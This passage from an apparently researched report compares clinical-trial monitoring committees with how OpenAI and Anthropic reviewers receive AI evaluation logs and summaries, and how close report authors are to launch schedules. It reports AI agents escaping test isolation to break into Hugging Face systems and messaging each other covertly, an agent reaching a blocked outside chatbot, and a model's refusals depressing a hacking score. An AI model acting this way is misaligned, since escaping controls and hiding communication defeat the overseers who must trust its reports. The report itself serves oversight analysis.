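Joseph Costantino, who helped run a data coordinating centre at the University of Pittsburgh, argued the opposite at the same meeting. In his view, the statistician who works with the unblinded data every day is the one who actually monitors the trial for safety and alerts the committee when something goes wrong. He thought replacing that person with someone remote from daily operations would protect the trial's integrity but make its patients less safe.

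Costantino also pointed out that committee members have conflicts of their own. They may belong to groups running similar trials, or have colleagues who do, and everyone accepts some risk of a breach to protect patients. He wanted FDA to weigh the statistician's role in the same way.

In 2004, the journal *Statistics in Medicine* published a set of papers on the dispute by statisticians from the FDA, universities and Merck. John Bryant wrote about the US cancer cooperative groups, networks of hospitals that run publicly funded cancer trials. These groups had developed under the traditional arrangement, in which the trial's main statistician also reports to the committee.

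DeMets and colleagues give the defenders' reasoning. A statistician who helped design the trial knows the treatment, how the hospitals collect data and what worries the investigators. An outsider without this knowledge is more likely to make errors or misunderstand the committee's questions. NIH had run trials this way for decades with good results, so the defenders thought the benefit of familiarity outweighed the risk of bias.

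Almost everyone accepted the point about familiarity. DeMets and colleagues wrote that "independence cannot mean ignorance." They proposed involving the independent statistician early, in designing the trial and planning its data collection, and then keeping that person out of later decisions about changing the trial. They didn't think this would be too hard even for NIH, since most coordinating centres already separated data management from analysis to some degree.

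Ellenberg describes a cheaper compromise. The trial's usual statistician prepares the interim reports, and if somebody proposes changing the trial's design, a second statistician who has not seen the results handles the change. The committee keeps the person who knows the trial best, and most trials never need the second statistician. However, this only addresses bias in design changes. If the usual statistician works for the sponsor, a sponsor employee still chooses what the committee reads.

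Janet Wittes, a statistician who had worked at NIH, said at the 2001 meeting that people were conflating confidentiality, conflicts of interest and credibility, which are separate problems that might each call for a different arrangement. For example, a salaried NIH statistician has no financial stake in the drug but can still reveal results, while an outside contractor may keep results confidential but still want to please the client.

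An outsider can learn about a trial before it starts, but a statistician who has seen interim results can't forget them when the design is discussed, so the case for an outsider seems stronger to the extent that familiarity can be taught. Learning takes time and money, though, and a sponsor that hires an outsider late or pays for only a few tables may end up with the disadvantages of both arrangements. By 2012 Ellenberg thought the dispute was settling in favour of keeping interim results from the people who run a trial. She added that this works only if both statisticians know the trial well.

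### When the sponsor is the government

Government agencies have been slower than companies to accept the separation. NIH staff who managed a trial usually sat through the whole committee meeting, including the closed session. One justification was that a public agency has no drug to sell. Wittes also noted that an official responsible for public money finds it hard to change a trial on a committee's advice without knowing the reasons.

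DeMets and colleagues observe that an NIH scientist may believe strongly in the idea being tested, and that an institute under budget pressure wants successful trials. Ellenberg reports that during the Women's Health Initiative, a large set of trials in older women, the NIH's heart institute refused to let the monitoring committee discuss its recommendations without institute staff present. At times the institute also pressed the committee about what to recommend. Some outside experts on such committees depend on NIH grants, so they have a reason not to insist on meeting privately. The heart institute later changed its policy to allow private sessions.

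This is closer to filtering than anything on record in LIGHT or AstraZeneca's trial, although the institute pressured the judges rather than interfering with their evidence.

### Early-phase trials

Drug companies raised a different objection in 2024, when FDA asked for comments on its new draft guidance. The trade group PhRMA argued that an independent statistician between the sponsor and the committee might be unnecessary in early trials, because these trials are often exploratory and the sponsor's study team must have access to the data throughout (Hayes, 2024, *Industry advises practical fixes for new FDA guidance on data monitoring committees*).

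There are good reasons for this. Early trials are meant to find a safe dose or a first sign of benefit, and the company has to adjust as it learns. Outside committees can also be too slow. Wittes told the 2001 meeting that the ones she had sat on for first-stage trials were "singularly ineffective" because the trials moved so quickly. DeMets and colleagues also thought that early trials don't usually warrant an outside committee, unless the treatment is especially risky or the patients are vulnerable.

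Walters still wanted someone independent to look at the data, in case an investigator trying something new deceived themselves. That person could work at the same company. For a company's wider programme of trials, DeMets and colleagues similarly suggest an internal committee of employees who work on other projects, perhaps with outside advisers.

PhRMA's objection is a good reason to let the sponsor see early results, but it doesn't justify letting the study team control what a reviewer sees.

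PhRMA also asked FDA to acknowledge that some committees may not evaluate whether a drug works. But the medical device association AdvaMed and the drug company Regeneron objected to wording in the draft that could keep a committee reviewing safety from seeing data on benefit. Fleming, Ellenberg and DeMets had pointed out in 2018 that without those data, a committee would see the extra bleeding caused by an anti-clotting drug but not any heart attacks or deaths it prevented.

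### What anyone has measured

Surveys of monitoring committees have mostly recorded how many trials have one and who attends its meetings. DeMets and colleagues cite a 1995 survey of trials sponsored by NIH. About three quarters of the 82 multicentre trials had a committee, compared with a third of the 42 single-centre trials. NIH appointed the members in 70% of cases. The trial's own leaders attended the entire committee meeting 30% of the time, so they could hear the interim results.

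Those figures are old, and they describe public trials from before FDA's guidance. The evidence on company trials is mainly expert opinion. In 2004, DeMets and colleagues called it "reasonably common (but not universal)" for company staff to remain blinded. In 2012, Ellenberg wrote that most industry trials and some government ones had adopted the two-statistician model. The DAMOCLES project, a large study of committee practice commissioned by the UK's health technology assessment programme, found near-unanimous agreement that interim data should be confidential, but trials do not always follow that principle, as LIGHT showed.

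No published study appears to have measured whether trials with an independent statistician detect harm sooner, make fewer errors or reach more reliable conclusions than trials without one. Ellenberg judged that the model has worked well for many trials, and DeMets and colleagues described it as apparently "quite successful", but both relied on experience rather than a comparison. Walters asked for such research at the 2001 meeting, suggesting that FDA regularly check committees' makeup and how often they stopped trials early.

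Trials with and without an outside statistician would be difficult to compare fairly, because companies are more likely to hire one for large trials with deaths at stake, and those trials differ from the rest in many other ways. The number of trials stopped early wouldn't be a reliable measure either, because a committee can stop a trial too soon as well as too late. A more direct test would be to have a second statistician rebuild the interim reports from the stored data of finished trials and look for important results that the committee never received.

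## Do AI developers' review bodies see evaluation logs or summaries?

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who judge a model's safety rely on reports that their colleagues write. Both companies' published policies require these reports, but neither policy requires anyone to share the underlying evaluation logs. OpenAI's policy gives reviewers more scope to see logs, because its Safety Advisory Group also reviews "all other relevant materials" and can ask for further evidence.

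A policy sets a minimum, so reviewers may read logs even if the policy doesn't mention them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders, who can probably see any test record they ask for, and Anthropic's chief executive presumably can too. Other developers, such as Microsoft, Meta and xAI, may have different practices.

The main documents are the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) still listed 3.4 as the newest version. Under these two documents, the evidence travels like this:

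| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | Its own staff, sometimes with outside testers | Its own staff, sometimes with outside testers |
| Who writes the report | Staff from a team that the framework doesn't name | Internal subject matter experts |
| Who judges it | The Safety Advisory Group, which advises the company's leadership | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
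| What the judges must receive | A Capabilities Report, plus a Safeguards Report if the model has reached a danger threshold | A Risk Report, comments from other staff and any available comments from outsiders |
| Whether they can ask for more | Yes: more tests, more evidence about safeguards, outside expert opinion | No set procedure, though the chief executive can presumably order more tests |
| What the board receives | Reports and information that it requires from leadership | The decision, the Risk Report and the staff comments, usually after approval |
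| Whether anyone must deliver logs | No | No |

### OpenAI's Capabilities Report

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, had the Preparedness team "run evaluations, and synthesize reports", so one team would both test the models and summarise the results. The 2025 version doesn't specify who compiles the Capabilities Report. The same team may well do it, since OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document about the company's legal duties, still lists a Head of Preparedness.

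Before deployment, OpenAI runs a set of automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, on every model that its Preparedness Framework covers. The results go into the Capabilities Report, along with any "noteworthy observations". It would be noteworthy if a model scored badly on a hacking test because it kept refusing, as in the case that Dubois and colleagues described, but the report would include this only if somebody read enough of the log to find the refusals and decided they were worth mentioning.

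If the scores fell below the levels set in advance, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) may recommend no further action. If it wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", which might involve experts trying to misuse the model, a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. The framework also counts "any other activity requested by SAG" as a deep dive, which could easily include an analysis of the logs.

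The group has wide powers to ask for more information, but it has little reason to order a deep dive into a falsely low score unless the report mentions that something looked odd. A low score leads towards "no further action", whereas a high score triggers expensive safeguards, which gives people at the company a strong reason to check it. The Capabilities Report also affects whether outsiders get involved, since OpenAI gives the report's results as an example of why a model might need independent testing.

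An appendix listing the group's duties makes it responsible for reviewing the reports and "all other relevant materials" for each deployment the framework covers. Read literally, this includes any relevant log. But staff have no matching duty to send the logs, and OpenAI doesn't specify who decides what is relevant. A reviewer who hasn't heard about the refusals has no particular reason to think the log matters.

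The group may also ask an independent expert, such as a biologist, for an opinion on the evidence it has received. An expert could spot a badly designed laboratory question that a panel of executives would miss. But an expert who sees only the evidence prepared for the group can find bad reasoning more easily than missing results.

Before the tests begin, the group reviews and approves the threat models and decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. This gives it some influence over what staff look for, but not over which findings they report.

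### OpenAI's Safeguards Report

A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and staff describe these in a second document, the Safeguards Report. The report should list the ways the model could cause severe harm and the safeguards against each, and detail how well those safeguards work. It should also assess the remaining risk and state any notable limitations of the information.

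If the model could help someone make a biological weapon, OpenAI might argue that users can't get this help because the model refuses and is hard to trick. The framework's examples of supporting evidence include expert attempts to get around the refusals, the results of public competitions to do the same, and the number of successful tricks found in earlier deployments. Each summarizes many conversations as a count or a rate, which is reasonable when the question is how often a safeguard fails.

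A summary such as a failure rate works less well when the question is whether the model itself can be trusted. OpenAI might argue that a model reliably follows instructions, and it gives two examples of evidence against that claim, which are trying to escape from a container (a sealed-off computing environment) and lying to appease a user. One clear escape attempt could be more important than an average over thousands of ordinary conversations. Reviewers would need to know what the model did, what it had been told and what it wrote beforehand, none of which a failure rate includes.

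A Safeguards Report also includes its writers' own view of the remaining risk, so OpenAI's reviewers get the evidence and a colleague's conclusion together. In contrast, the statistical centres that Fisher and colleagues described were supposed to give a trial's monitoring committee analyses without conclusions.

OpenAI's review group can accept the conclusion and recommend deployment, ask for further evaluation of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. OpenAI says the group will try to make its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That is sensible for a company with products to ship, but it may make it harder to justify a broad request, such as one for all the logs of a test.

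### From the advisory group to the board

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can make decisions without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. It has "visibility into processes", can review a decision, and can require reports and information from leadership. The board can reverse a decision. The full board also gets periodic briefings, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*.

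The committee has strong formal power to require information, and nothing in the framework prevents it from asking for logs. But the information comes from the executives whose decisions the committee oversees, so a director would have to suspect that a test had left something out before asking what it was.

OpenAI promises to document the reports that go to the advisory group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Someone could later compare a report with the logs if the company had kept those too. The framework mentions an uneditable database of everything an AI agent does as an example of a safeguard against a misbehaving model, but it doesn't require one for evaluations.

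Other employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, except for highly sensitive information. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said outside safety researchers would get "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot programme looks much more restrictive. Even employee-level access would entitle them only to a summary under the framework.

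### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI published four documents in 2026 that could have changed what its reviewers receive, and announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework itself.

The Frontier Governance Framework came first, in May. It explains how OpenAI meets its obligations under California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice, and it introduces another summary, the Safety and Security Model Report, which documents the company's risk assessment of each model. OpenAI must also record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. The section on responsibility mostly names legal entities. One OpenAI company is responsible for compliance in California, and the directors of its Irish company oversee the risks for EU purposes. The section refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness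 Framework for details of who decides on deployment. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach.

According to the May document, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out, without direct evidence that it had. A thin report does less damage if reviewers count doubt against the model. But they can do this only if they know the evidence is thin, and they depend on the report for that.

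On 18 August, OpenAI announced the rewrite of its safety framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had concluded the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. Its forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached "Critical", the highest threshold for hacking. OpenAI kept using the framework in the meantime. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, says the company had gathered more evidence, run additional evaluations and concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. The 2025 framework is meant to work this way, with a first assessment followed by deeper testing, regardless of who asked for the extra tests in this case. The rewrite could change what the advisory group receives, so the 2025 procedure may not last.

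Later in September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument about how risky something is, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

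A safety case is still a summary, and a more argumentative one than a table of scores. However, each claim in it has to rest on evidence, which a reviewer can ask to see. If the case claims that a model never tried to leave its test environment, the reviewer knows which logs to request. A list of noteworthy observations doesn't help in this way, because a reviewer can't tell from the list what was left out. But the people who write a safety case are trying to show that something is safe, which isn't the best frame of mind for finding evidence to the contrary.

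### Reviews at each stage of a model's life

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company handles a model from training to release, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A model starts in an isolated research environment, moves on to employees who use it for real work, and then goes to the public. Before each move, OpenAI reviews the model and its safeguards for safety. If the evidence is insufficient, the company may stop training or hold back the release.

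These reviews start earlier than the old ones usually did. The 2025 framework was mainly about deployment, and it covered a model still in development only if OpenAI's forecasts suggested a severe risk. But the advisory group has a looser role in the new reviews. Under the 2025 framework it must assess every covered deployment, whereas for the new reviews 日本時事新聞 reports only that it may check the decisions made at each stage, under the oversight of the board's committee.

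The new process does draw on detailed records. Before employees get a model, OpenAI tests how it behaves, partly by replaying records of real work from Codex, its coding agent. Before the public gets the model, staff review the alerts that monitoring software raised while employees were using it. The alerts cover only part of that use, but they are selected by software rather than by employees who have a release date to meet.

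OpenAI can also read its records quickly. On 20 September, an AI agent doing a training task found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot, which its environment was supposed to block. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after two and a half hours. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. A company that can monitor training this quickly could also search evaluation logs for its reviewers.

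OpenAI hadn't been monitoring its models as closely in July. During an internal hacking evaluation, its models got round the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another also exchanged messages through an internal service for storing software packages. Monitoring wasn't running on the model that escaped. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. The package service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day.

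A reviewer could not have learned any of this from the score on that evaluation. Anyone reporting honestly would mention a break-in at another company, but a busy tester might put something smaller, such as a single message from one isolated agent to another, down to a quirk of the test environment. Whether the advisory group hears about such a message depends on that tester's judgement.

OpenAI's disclosure rules give staff another way to raise such things. Any employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and if people disagree, the advisory group decides. The group can therefore hear about an incident that never appeared in a Capabilities Report, but only if the proposal is disputed and somebody has already recognised the event as an incident.

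### Anthropic's Risk Reports

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its two reports parallel Anthropic's. Anthropic introduced Capability Reports and Safeguard Reports in October 2024 because it expected that compiling all the available evidence would give decision-makers a fuller picture of the risk. This is a good argument for summaries, since someone reading logs one at a time can easily miss a pattern across tests.

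In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and moved to Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months rather than with each new model. They cover all the models the company has released and some that only its employees use. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks. If it starts using a powerful model internally between reports, it has to explain in the next Risk Report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

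Anthropic's policy requires its report to document each model's capability and behaviour evaluations, their results and, "as appropriate", other evidence the company considered. The report also covers safeguards, the remaining risk from each threat, and whether the benefits justify the risks. So the results must be included, but the report's writers decide how much of the material behind them to include.

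Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff then comment on it, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places where it needs more evidence. The company usually asks trusted outsiders to comment too. The report and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Those two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what happens to the models.

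Anthropic's practice of sending the comments along with the report is a safeguard. The report's writers may revise their draft in response to a criticism, but they can't keep the criticism from the chief executive. OpenAI's 2025 framework doesn't require this. However, Anthropic doesn't specify who can comment or whether those people have seen the logs. A colleague who reads only the draft can point out that a conclusion doesn't follow from a result, but is unlikely to notice that a result has been left out.

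At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge the evidence and also make the decision, whereas at OpenAI a panel judges the evidence and the leadership decides. Anthropic's policy has no equivalent of OpenAI's deep dive, but this may make little practical difference, because the people receiving the report run the company and can ask for whatever they want.

### What Anthropic's board and trustees receive

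After the two executives approve a Risk Report, they promptly send it, with their decision and the staff comments, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors. The policy doesn't require them to send the outsiders' comments, although they could include them.

The board and the trust therefore usually learn of the decision after it has been made. They must approve the Risk Report, however, if a major part of Anthropic's case for going ahead is that other companies' models already pose similar risks. The report must then compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the risk assessment, and cover the benefits of going ahead and Anthropic's efforts to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. These added requirements don't include evaluation logs.

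Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly on training, evaluations, safeguards and risk analyses, and the trust can request an external review of a Risk Report. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it has followed its main procedures. That check could confirm that a report reached the board, but it isn't meant to judge the substance.

Anthropic also shares its Risk Reports widely inside the company. At least 200 employees must receive the complete version, and other staff with regular clearance get one with minimal redactions. Until July 2026, everyone with regular clearance was supposed to get the full text. Anthropic narrowed access because some information might be both important to the risk assessment and too sensitive to share so widely.

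Sharing a report widely makes it harder to leave something out unnoticed. A tester who saw a model do something alarming that the report omits can complain, anonymously if necessary. Anthropic must investigate, and it must promptly tell the board if the complaint is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. But this depends on a tester who saw the behavior reading the report and being willing to complain about a colleague's work.

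### What the reports have disclosed

At least one internal report at Anthropic included a weakness in the company's own tests. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering, or giving it several attempts and keeping the best (Anthropic, 2026). Without these, the tests could have made the model look less capable than it was. The company said that its internal Capability Report disclosed the problem, and that it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated the model was low.

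This counts in favour of summaries, because the people deciding had been told about the weakness. But it is only one example, from the company's own account. It also concerns a flaw that the staff knew about, and an author can't disclose a flaw that nobody has noticed.

These decisions have since become harder to base on scores. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two people reading the same report will probably reach the same conclusion when a test has a clear pass mark, but when the conclusion rests on an expert's impression of how a model works, a decision-maker who wants to check it has to look at the model's work.

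Anthropic has also moved away from fixing its tests in advance. In 2024 it explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand, so staff would instead make the case that a model was far enough from a danger threshold. This is understandable because a test can become useless within months. But it leaves the board without an approved list to check for missing results, whereas a clinical trial's monitoring committee knows from the analysis plan which tables to expect.

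### Plans for logs at Anthropic

Anthropic's policy includes logs in its plans for models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. The company intends to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state. It would keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems, and training that departs from the company's published principles. Evaluations might well count as critical development work, although Anthropic doesn't say so.

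This would be a much better record than most reviewers can expect to get. But Anthropic plans to put the status of this work and the "noteworthy findings" from it in its Risk Reports. OpenAI also describes the observations in its Capabilities Report as "noteworthy". Under both policies, decision-makers receive what someone else has judged noteworthy.

In its recommendations to the industry, Anthropic warns that AI systems might do much of the research and analysis behind risk assessments, and might also be good at deception. In that case, it says, developers should carefully consider whether AI systems have tampered with the key evidence. If a model helps write the report on itself or its successor, separating the staff who run tests from the staff who want a launch won't be enough. Someone will also need a copy of the logs that the model couldn't have altered.

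### Google DeepMind's councils

At Google DeepMind, existing committees do the review. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes the company's policy for models that reach an "alert threshold", a test result suggesting that a dangerous capability may be close. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" then review and approve a response plan. The examples given are Google DeepMind's council for the safety of very advanced AI, its responsibility and safety council, and Google's trust and compliance council.

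In that passage, the councils approve a plan for dealing with a problem after somebody has decided that the test results amount to one. If staff wrongly conclude that a model is below the threshold, the councils have nothing to approve under the rule, though they may hear about the model in other ways.

### Asking for a new test or for the old log

A clinical trial's monitoring committee also reads a summary, so doing so isn't a fault in itself. The committee is protected because an outsider with all the data writes the summary and will run another analysis if asked. OpenAI's advisory group can ask for a great deal, but unless it calls in outsiders, the company's own staff answer its questions. If they left something out because they thought it unimportant, they may well make the same judgment when the group asks.

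The kind of evidence a reviewer requests also matters. OpenAI's framework is most specific about new evidence, such as expert attacks, laboratory studies and outside evaluations. These can reveal abilities that the first tests missed, but they are slow and expensive, and a model that refused to cooperate the first time may refuse again. Dubois and colleagues found out why their hacking scores were so low by reading some of the runs they already had. A reviewer could similarly ask to read twenty low-scoring runs, picked at random by someone other than the report's author. Both policies would allow this request, but neither requires anyone to offer the runs unasked.

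Outsiders can't tell how often reviewers already open the evaluation logs. If a company's systems record who opens each log, the company could easily count how many of the logs behind a Capabilities Report or a Risk Report a reviewer had opened before the decision.

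## How closely are the authors of those summaries tied to launch schedules?

At OpenAI, the people who test models for dangerous abilities report to an executive who also has a research role. A former employee who wrote safety reports for 12 launches says the company moves too fast. Anthropic publishes its main risk assessments on a separate timetable from its releases. But there appears to be no published account of a deadline changing what a particular report said.

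An author could be tied to a launch by sharing a manager or deadline with the launch team. The author's pay or promotion could also depend on releases. An author who belonged to the team that fixed the model's problems would be judging their own work.

| Possible tie | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Same manager | OpenAI's safety teams report to its Vice President of Research and Safety | Whether she is responsible for release dates, and who manages Anthropic's report writers |
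| Same deadline | Both companies publish safety documents with new models, but Anthropic's Risk Reports come out separately | How long staff get to write the internal reports |
| Pay or promotion | OpenAI offered its head of preparedness a salary plus equity | Whether bonuses or promotions depend on launches |
| Same team fixes and reports | OpenAI gave one person responsibility for tests, thresholds and safeguards | Who writes the Capabilities Report, and whether Anthropic's authors also build safeguards |

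### Who manages OpenAI's evaluators

In 2023, OpenAI made Preparedness a separate team to assess the safety of its models, alongside a Safety Systems team that worked on deploying them safely, according to techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). By December 2025 the separation had narrowed. OpenAI was advertising for a head of preparedness who would work within Safety Systems, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported. The job had been without a dedicated permanent head since Joaquin Quiñonero Candela left it earlier that year. (He announced that he had become an intern at the company, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.)

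In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of Safety Systems, announced that he was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the new Vice President of Research and Safety. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026), this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research lead.

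Chen argued that this would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026). He has a point, because a safety team involved from the start can ask for more testing time before anyone has promised a date, while one that hears about a launch only a week beforehand can do little except approve or object.

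The disadvantage is that one executive may now have to weigh a worrying test result against the research schedule. With two managers, a disagreement would be more likely to reach someone above them. But Glaese may not control release dates, which product executives could set instead.

### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given responsibility for biological risks, hacking and other subjects to senior staff in existing teams. On 17 August, Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* and concluded that "no single team now holds the whole picture."

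OpenAI denied it the next day. A spokesperson told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report. Constantin added the denial to the article and acknowledged she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

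The two sides agree that different senior people are responsible for different risks, but disagree about whether those people still form a team. Either way, those people report to Jain, who worked under Glaese after the July reorganisation, so the dispute makes little difference to whether evaluators and researchers share a manager.

The change may matter more for the summary report. If the specialists no longer work as a team, whoever compiles the Capabilities Report has to combine findings from several groups, and nobody might be responsible for noticing a pattern across biology and hacking tests. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the change as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development," according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

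### Writing to a launch date

Complaints about rushed testing at OpenAI go back at least to 2024. According to techyes' *OpenAI is plagued by safety concerns*, an anonymous source told *The Washington Post* that the company had hurried its safety tests and planned the launch party before knowing whether the product was safe. This account comes from only one person, and OpenAI has since rewritten its testing policy.

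A more recent complaint came from David Robinson, who spent three and a half years at OpenAI and wrote the safety reports behind 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). That is an average of one every three and a half months. In an essay for *The Atlantic* in October 2026, he wrote that his former colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026).

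Robinson was well placed to see how launch dates affect reports. But he led work on transparency, so his reports were probably the ones OpenAI publishes, not the Capabilities Reports that its Safety Advisory Group reads. His main example of carelessness was the escape of OpenAI's models during testing, and he doesn't say in either news report that a deadline changed a finding.

OpenAI's management agrees that the pace has increased. According to Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left*, Chen said that "release cycles have come down greatly" because the company was training models much faster, and that coordinating safety work was harder than ever. Gizmodo also pointed out that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI had cut safety procedures to speed up releases. A company can shorten its release cycles without testing less, because automated tests can run quickly and in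 parallel. Reading the results is harder to speed up, although software can help.

A public report released with the model must be finished by launch day. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra appeared on 3 September 2026, the day of the release. The change log in the model's full safety report (OpenAI, 2026) shows that on 22 September the company added Astra's results on updated versions of some alignment tests, which look at how a model behaves. Readers on launch day did not have those results, but OpenAI may simply have improved its tests in the meantime, and it did record the date of the change. The internal report must be ready earlier, since the advisory group needs it before recommending a release, but OpenAI has not said how much earlier.

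### Anthropic's separate timetable

Anthropic releases a system card, a long public document about a model's abilities, behaviour and safety tests, with each new model. Its Risk Reports are due every three to six months instead, and each must cover the company's models up to a date no more than 30 days before publication. Risk Report authors therefore still have a deadline, but they can miss it by a week without delaying a product.

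A report that doesn't hold up a launch may also arrive too late to inform it. If Anthropic released a model just after one report's cutoff date, the model might not appear in a full report for about seven months. This is acceptable if the new model is much like the old ones. But Anthropic requires a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, which ties the authors to the launch date again. If the model is only for internal use, the analysis is due within 30 days of the company deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks.

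Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the judgement calls about how the policy applies, therefore has to decide whether a new model is "significantly more capable." Deciding that it is creates more work at the busiest time, and the same officer also approves releases. The policy does not specify who manages the experts who draft the Risk Reports.

The separate timetable also may not free the evidence from launch pressure. Anthropic says its Risk Reports share a lot of content with system cards. If staff rushed a test for a system card and the Risk Report reuses the result two months later, the report's authors have had more time to think about the result but may have no better data.

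There is little public evidence about the pressure on Anthropic's authors. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most," according to Tech Brew (2026). That could refer to many things besides launches. Anthropic acknowledges that its safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities," and gives this as one reason for publishing those goals.

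### Pay, promotion and marking one's own work

OpenAI's 2025 job posting for a head of preparedness offered $550,000 a year plus equity. Equity gives its owner an interest in the company's value, which a successful launch may raise and a disaster may destroy. That interest grows as a stock market listing approaches, and Calcalist reported that OpenAI was preparing for one that could value it at around $1 trillion. Equity ties employees to the company's general success, but it doesn't show whether a manager would hold a delayed launch against an evaluator at promotion time.

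An outside organisation that formally reviews one of Anthropic's Risk Reports may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and neither may the individual reviewers or anyone above them in their chain of command. Anthropic also says it will avoid reviewers whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on working with companies like itself. The employees who draft the report could hardly meet that standard, so it can't apply to them.

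There is stronger evidence that OpenAI has combined the jobs of fixing models and reporting on them. The head of preparedness was to develop threat models, run capability evaluations, set risk thresholds and determine when a model needed more safeguards. Heidecke's responsibilities had included both aligning models (training them to behave as intended) and testing them for dangerous abilities. Glaese was already head of alignment when she took over the safety teams, according to Gizmodo.

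There are good reasons to combine these jobs, since someone who has spent months stopping a model from lying knows which lies to look for. But that person also has a view about whether the fix worked. If a later test finds three lies in a thousand conversations, they may honestly regard these as leftovers, while someone who didn't work on the fix might want to know what the three had in common. OpenAI has not said whether the people who build a safeguard also write the Safeguards Report's section on it.

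### When safety concerns changed the schedule

OpenAI has repeatedly let safety concerns delay its work. On 7 August 2026 it said it would slow the release of Astra because of the model's hacking ability. Earlier that week, its staff had said they were slowing testing while they improved security, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Because the release was also delayed, slower testing did not have to mean less testing. Anthropic described its June release of a safer version of Mythos, its most capable hacking model, as "deliberately more conservative."

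On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. It had also put its largest training run on hold, and its new monitoring system would add about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The next day, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) noted that OpenAI had given no restart date for the largest run. OpenAI paused training again from 20 September to 1 October, after an agent reached an outside chatbot.

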